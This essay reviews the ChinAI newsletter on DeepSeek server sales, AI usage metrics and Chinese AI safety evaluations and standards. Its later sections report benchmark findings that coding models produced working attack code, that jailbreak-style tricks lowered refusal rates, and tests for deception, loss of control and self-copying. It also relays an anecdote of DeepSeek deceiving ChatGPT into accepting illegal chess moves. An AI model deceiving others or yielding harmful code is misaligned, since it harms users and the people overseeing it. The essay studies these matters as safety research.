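The evidence came from *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine* (Zhao, 2025), a report for the trade outlet Leiphone. Sales were excellent at first, and some leading manufacturers sold close to 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) worth of the machines in the first half of 2025. A machine with Nvidia's H20 chips typically cost 1.3 million yuan (about $180,000). Then demand fell. One salesman's daily enquiries dropped from hundreds to little more than ten after April, and typical budgets shrank from tens of millions of yuan to hundreds of thousands.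 When Zhao asked around the industry about repeat customers, she found only one, a research institute that had bought two more machines.

Ding drew three explanations from Zhao's report. The first was that vendors advertised that a machine worked with an application, but adapted it only once they had a customer. The delay was generally about a month, which is too short to explain a collapse in demand but makes the early counts suspect. The 72 governments probably included some where little was working yet.

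Local data was a more lasting problem. DeepSeek's training data didn't cover any particular hospital's patients or procedures, so someone has to connect the model to the hospital's records or train it further on them. Chinese hospitals often keep records of uneven quality in separate systems that don't share data. Small hospitals may have few usable digital systems, and at large ones too many people may want to use the machine at once. Vendors told Zhao they had given demonstrations to hospital leaders who asked no questions and never called back.

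The third explanation was that many buyers had not thought about what they would get for their money. State-owned companies and local governments wanted to report that they had DeepSeek. Even the leading manufacturers sold the accompanying software with only 10% to 20% of their machines. Zhao compared this to the Chinese story of a man who buys a box of pearls, keeps the box and returns the pearls. She also described a nearly 30-page tender in which a state-owned company in Guangdong used only six lines to say what it wanted to buy and did not mention the type of chip.

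One dealer who had sold 20 or 30 machines knew of one in real use, at a trading company with hundreds of shops. The company used it for customer service, so that each employee could look after four or five shops instead of one or two, and expected to recover the cost in 2026. But the company had installed its own model, so this may not be an example of DeepSeek's spread.

Zhao's reporting is convincing about the market for these machines but less convincing about how much people used DeepSeek. Her sources were mostly people selling hardware, some of whom appear under pseudonyms. A few months is also very early to expect anyone to need a second server. Neither she nor Ding checked whether all of the 72 governments had bought machines, or what they were doing with them.

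Buying a machine was only one way to get DeepSeek. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Sets Up Race for Chinese Dominance in AI* (2025) describes how Tencent quietly built R1 into search on WeChat, whose 1.38 billion monthly users didn't need to buy anything to use it. Ding's own theory also predicts that a general-purpose technology will spread slowly at first in any country. A slow start in China is therefore weak evidence of a Chinese diffusion deficit without an American comparison, which #321 lacks.

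ChinAI returned to the machines in early 2026 with #348, a translation of Leiphone's review of the year. Leiphone reporter Yilun Liu wrote that they had become "things of the past" after only four months. Some ran only the smaller, distilled versions of DeepSeek, and buyers had trouble updating the software without new hardware. Many companies gave up the idea once they realised they had nobody who could maintain the system. This detail fits Ding's theory best, because the companies lacked ordinary technical skill. But Liu was mostly summarising Leiphone's earlier articles, so #348 adds detail to #321 without independently confirming it.

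### Running an open model well

Issue #301 (24 February 2025) does compare countries, using tests by the Chinese organisation SuperCLUE of 18 websites where other companies offered R1 to the public. According to Finadium's *DeepSeek-R1 stability on 3rd party platforms*, foreign services such as Perplexity and Poe performed better than Chinese ones such as SiliconFlow. Ding concluded that the United States might benefit more from R1 than China would.

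The point is clever, since an open model gives its home country no exclusive advantage, but the test supports it only weakly. SuperCLUE ran the test about a month after R1 came out, when Chinese demand was surging and chips were scarce. A website's reliability in one busy month is poor evidence of which economy will gain more over ten years.

### How many people use AI, and how much

Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China, or roughly 230 million, used a generative AI product in 2025. The Wire China, which reported the figure in February 2026, noted that the share was lower than in the United States and other major markets. Microsoft's estimate is probably too low. Constellation Research's *DeepSeek's launch set off China's AI boom* points out that Microsoft's usage data lean towards desktop computers, and many Chinese people go online mainly by phone.

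The same Microsoft research found that DeepSeek's launch more than doubled AI use in China, and that the new users stayed. The word "narrow" in the title of #321 therefore fits the server market but not consumer use.

Between January and March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen app gained the most users while DeepSeek's growth slowed, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI app market*. Chinese companies spent heavily on some of this growth, giving away cash and other gifts over the New Year holiday, and orders placed through Qwen overwhelmed bubble tea shops. The user counts include people who opened an app to claim a gift and may not use it for anything else.

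The Chinese industry likes to measure depth of use by the number of tokens that models process. Ding's issue #299 (10 February 2025) featured a report by QbitAI (2025), *In the Age of AI Don't Look for Unicorns*, which found at least 200 Chinese companies using more than a billion tokens a day. In one example of how QbitAI reached such numbers, the homework app Question.AI had nearly 600,000 daily users, who each had about three exchanges of 500 tokens, for a total of about 900 million tokens a day.

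The report covers the second half of 2024, before R1, so it shows that heavy use of language models in China did not begin with DeepSeek. It is less helpful on diffusion within China. One of its examples, Question.AI, is made for foreign markets and was among the most downloaded AI apps in the United States. Another, Zhumengdao, offers AI companions to about 100,000 people a day. Both are consumer apps, which Ding already expects China to spread well. QbitAI also mentions carmakers, banks and retailers, but gives few figures for them.

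Fortune (2026) reported in April that China was by then processing 140 trillion tokens a day, a 1,400-fold increase from 100 billion at the start of 2024. That comes to about 100,000 tokens a day for every person in the country. But most of the tokens come from one company. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* attributes more than 120 trillion a day to ByteDance's Doubao model.

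A large token total can also come from a small number of people. One heavy developer may use more tokens in a day than 10,000 ordinary users, according to Yicai Global's *Tokens Are Becoming New Standard to Measure Tech Firm's Competitiveness*. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, has proposed instead counting active AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) cited an estimate of 79.4 million active agents worldwide in 2026, up from 28.6 million in 2025. An agent can be active without doing anything useful, though, so this measure has some of the same weakness.

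Ding's theory is about ordinary businesses, and none of these figures shows how many such businesses have changed the way they work. A single survey of Chinese and American insurers, shippers and small manufacturers on this question would be a much better test of the diffusion deficit than token counts or server sales.

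## What ChinAI showed of Chinese views on AI safety

ChinAI also covers what Chinese institutions write about the dangers of AI. Their documents are easy to misread because Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English, AI safety mostly means keeping a system from causing harm, while security usually means protecting a computer from hackers or a state from its enemies. Anquan can mean any of these, or several at once.

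English titles for China's national standard for chatbots and similar services differ on whether to use "safety" or "security". CSET calls it *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, while Digital Policy Alert calls it *TC260 adopted standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Ding often writes "safety/security", which is clumsy but keeps both meanings. He has not been consistent, though. In February 2024 he translated the title of a Tencent report with "Safety and Ethics" one week and "Security and Ethics" the next.

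Whether anquan is translated as "safety" or "security" can change what a policy seems to be about. The Chinese Communist Party has long wanted AI to be anquan, reliable and "controllable". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found that the party had historically used this phrase mainly for national security and China's own control over the technology, though it sounds like a worry about machines escaping human control. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 study that cites Sheehan's work, looked for Chinese equivalents of the British and American AI safety institutes. Its examples include tests from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which check under the single heading of "safety and values" whether a model helps with cyberattacks and whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP". A good anquan score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test questions.

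### CAICT and its AI Safety Benchmark

Ding has followed CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, more closely on this subject than any other institute. CAICT has tested AI products since 2018, helps write standards, and manages an alliance of companies and universities. Companies probably join its tests partly because a good score helps sell a product. CAICT's 2023 report on governing large models already discussed humans losing control of AI, alongside sexist stereotypes and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

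Ding (2024) translated the first-round results in *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark* (#261, 15 April). CAICT had put 7,343 questions to seven Chinese models and Meta's Llama 2. The questions covered 12 categories, including pornography, violence, dangerous chemicals, gender bias, corporate secrets and "anti-human tendencies". A model's responsibility score was the share of questions it answered accurately and appropriately. Its safety score also counted the questions it refused to answer, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score despite being useless. A model that answered 70% well and refused another 25% would score 70 for responsibility and 95 for safety.

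Ding was particularly interested in two of the benchmark's topics, "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", which sound like tests for an AI that might turn on people. However, "power" may be a mistranslation of "rights". The Chinese words for "power" (权力) and "rights" (权利) are both pronounced *quanli*, and CAICT's chart has the one for "rights". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* acknowledges that this could be a typing error, since the same chart contains two others, but considers "appeals for rights" more likely because Chinese legal scholars use that phrase for AI systems asking humans to grant them rights. A chatbot that asks for rights is much less worrying than one that seeks power. Either way, the first round's 12 categories included anti-human tendencies but neither power nor rights, so #261 is weak evidence that CAICT was testing for power-seeking in 2024.

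CAICT released its second-quarter results that July, and Ding returned to the benchmark in #276. By then CAICT had renamed the "content security" part "bottom lines/red lines". The new name can also mislead English readers, because AI safety researchers usually use "red lines" for dangers such as an AI copying itself without permission.

In June 2025 Ding checked whether three Chinese safety benchmarks were still being updated. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (#315) found that two had barely changed since their launch. SuperCLUE's safety benchmark, which covered traditional safety, responsible AI and instruction attacks, had last added models in January 2024, although SuperCLUE updated its other rankings at least weekly. Flames, a test of models' values from the Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023. Ding conceded that "abandoned" was probably too harsh, since companies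 could run some of the tests themselves and SuperCLUE had started a separate security benchmark with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

CAICT was the exception and published new results every quarter. At the end of 2024 it had tested 16 models against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads. But its first results for 2025 covered only hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, so Ding concluded that the benchmark was shrinking.

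He withdrew this conclusion in March 2026, in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (#351), because he had missed CAICT's tests of 15 coding models. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. It did not attribute most of its results to particular models, but at least five of Alibaba's must have been rated medium or high, because eleven models were and only six came from the other two companies.

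The detailed results are more worrying than the ratings. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the social enterprise Concordia AI, reported that non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes 53.7% of the time. CAICT tested only Chinese models, so the results don't show whether foreign ones were safer.

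Ding was too hard on himself. CAICT released the coding results in July 2025, a month after he checked, so he could not have found them. He could have known they were coming, because AI Safety in China had reported CAICT's plan to assess coding models in early 2024. He was also partly right that the benchmark had shrunk. AI Safety in China observed in 2026 that CAICT's published results for 2025 covered only hallucinations and coding, much less than the original benchmark.

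### Company reports and official rules

Some of ChinAI's other issues on safety deal with more ordinary problems. In *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment* (#254), Ding finished a series on a 76-page report that Tencent wrote with university researchers. One of the report's five chapters was about value alignment, the effort to make a model act in line with human values. Tencent linked alignment to faster innovation in language models, a view that suited its interests because it was developing one.

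Issue #271 covered changes to the generative AI standard written by TC260, a committee of China's national standards body. In guidance from February 2024, TC260 had encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as AI systems that deceive people or improve themselves. Its draft national standard of May 2024 left this out. For anyone looking for official concern about frontier risks, this deletion matters more than the changes to the model security requirements, which Geopolitechs' *What's in China's New National Standard* considered more significant. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the draft was mainly meant to stop AI from producing content the Communist Party objects to, including criticism of its monopoly on power.

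The loss was smaller than it sounds, because the February guidance had not told companies how to test for long-term risks. In September 2024 the same committee, TC260, also discussed biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control in a voluntary risk management framework. So TC260 was willing to write about frontier risks, but left them out of the more authoritative document.

Two other issues covered checks on disclosure. Issue #293 was about an assessment of the transparency of 15 models, and #306 about a test of how 23 platforms labelled AI-generated content.

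### How CAICT ranks the risks

The coding results also appear in a long CAICT report on AI safety from November 2025. In it, CAICT proposes ranking risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. AI Safety in China summarises the result:

| Priority | Example | CAICT's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High | None given | High severity and likelihood; already present in current systems |
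| Medium | Chatbots leaking data in certain industries | Relatively low severity, high likelihood, mature technology |
| Medium-low | Loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or its becoming self-aware | Very high severity, low near-term likelihood, immature technology |
| Low | Possibly, uses of AI still at the proof-of-concept stage | Little threat so far |

AGI means, roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. CAICT considers losing control of AGI extremely serious, but ranks that risk below a chatbot leaking data because it doesn't expect it to happen soon. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

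This method gives a lot of weight to timing. Likelihood and maturity overlap, since an immature technology is unlikely to cause a disaster soon, so a distant risk loses points twice. Multiplying harm by probability instead could reverse the ranking. For example, a data leak that would cost 10 million yuan and has a 90% chance of happening has an expected loss of 9 million yuan. A catastrophe that would cost 10 trillion yuan has a higher expected loss, 10 million yuan, even if its chance is one in a million.

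CAICT's approach is easier to defend as a way to decide what regulators should work on first. Regulators know how to reduce data leaks, and detailed rules are hard to write for a technology that doesn't exist yet. But by CAICT's criteria, loss of control should become a higher priority as AI improves, and AI has improved quickly since November 2025.

CAICT's report doesn't discuss AI's potential to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the danger, and AI Safety in China had earlier praised a CAICT white paper for discussing it.

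Ding had read only half the report when he wrote #351, and his summary covers the tests but not the ranking. In one test, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning DeepSeek's R1 produced involved "sensitive categories". They called this a new kind of content security risk, presumably because users can read R1's reasoning as well as its answer. Researchers at Peking University found a software fault, which counts as anquan just as censorship does. When they gave R1 the phrase "The distance between two paths in a tree", it could go on reasoning without ever stopping.

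Early in 2026 Ding translated half of a related report, a set of slides, in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* (ChinAI #343). Its four authors had ties to CAICT, CAICT's industry alliance, and the ministries of industry and public security. They listed "value alignment lapses" among the "unknown risks" of more capable models. They reported that all 15 models in CAICT's hallucination tests made things up more than 10% of the time. Ding was struck by how closely they followed foreign research, including a German study of ways to get round models' safeguards.

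Some of their other material was less impressive. The slides mention a game in which DeepSeek supposedly convinced ChatGPT that the rules of chess had changed, made several illegal moves and won. A popular YouTube chess channel had covered the match. The slides call the game Chinese chess, which Ding thought was a mistake.

### The people ChinAI's focus left out

The ChinAI issues on safety rely heavily on reports and tests by institutions and leave out much of what individual Chinese experts think. Some of these experts are considerably more worried than CAICT. Concordia AI's newsletter, which Ding recommended in #315, follows individual experts as well as institutions.

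In an essay that AI Safety in China covered in late 2025, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes letting the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou cites leading scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, and rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. The power to suspend AI was not the essay's main subject, and Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law now. ChinAI #262 had earlier tracked changes to a model AI law that Zhou worked on with other scholars at the academy.

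Scientists have gone further in public. In March 2024, 24 experts signed a statement in Beijing that proposed five red lines for AI: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and deceiving people. According to AI Safety in China, the signatories included the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister. Ding had written about Fu's views on AI in 2019, in #67.

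Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University expects AGI to take another 15 to 20 years, but thinks the danger of AI helping people make weapons of mass destruction has already risen from low to medium, as AI Safety in China reported. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, worries that terrorists could use AI models without safeguards to obtain dangerous biological materials. AI Safety in China also covered a scholar at Tongji University who wanted China to treat existential risk from AI as a matter of national security.

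ChinAI's readers also missed technical research that gives context for CAICT's tests. In late 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab and others tested seven leading models on realistic cyberattacks. The models carried out some simple attacks, but none got past working defences such as web application firewalls. CAICT had tested whether models would write attack code, which is easier than breaking into a defended network. But results like these go out of date quickly, and newer models are much better at long tasks.

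Concordia AI has its own bias, since it exists to promote AI safety, looks specifically for discussion of extreme risks, and has worked with CAICT on collecting examples of good practice. Someone who read only its newsletter could easily overestimate how many Chinese experts share Zhou's fears. ChinAI's reports and tests help correct this because they cover the more routine problems that Chinese institutions spend most of their time on.

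### Real concern, lower priority

Western observers disagree about how closely Chinese views on AI safety match Western ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quoted this as an example of a growing belief that Chinese and Western views were converging, and warned that the belief "deserves caution".

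There is good evidence that the concern is real. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that one of China's top seven officials warned at Davos about unrestrained competition in AI. In February 2025 leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw this as part of a shift towards more concrete discussion of catastrophic risks. On 25 April the Politburo, the party's second-highest decision-making body, held its first meeting in seven years on AI development and safety.

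On the same day, TC260 adopted the generative AI standard, whose draft had dropped the passage on long-term risks. CAICT's own comparison also supports the sceptics. CAICT found that foreign safety tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values. In an interview that Ding recommended in #351, Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar in Beijing, said that China relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government, and doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

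These two sets of evidence are consistent. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that frontier safety had grown from the concern of a few scientists into a possible policy priority, though still one below economic growth. CAICT's ranking and TC260's standard suggest that frontier safety also ranks below controlling AI output. Clark's sentence is therefore only half right, because Chinese and American experts may worry about the same risks, but Chinese institutions have so far devoted much less of their testing and rule-making to them.

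CAICT took a step towards changing this on 10 February 2026, when it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark. The new version adds tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and help with dangerous activities. It also covers AI agents and specific industries such as energy and finance. According to AI Safety in China, the first results of 2026 were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many often failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

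CAICT then invited companies to register for another round of tests in June and July. Ding highlighted tests of coding models, AI smartphones and the share of coding that AI does on its own. Concordia AI noted that the categories for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark and that CAICT had not made clear when it would test for all the frontier risks and publish the results.

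TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Its chair, Shanghai AI Lab director Zhou Bowen, has warned about loss of control, and at the group's first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". One vice-chair comes from CAICT and another from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. In April TC260 published its priorities for the year, which included agents, data protection and chatbots that act like people, but not loss of control.
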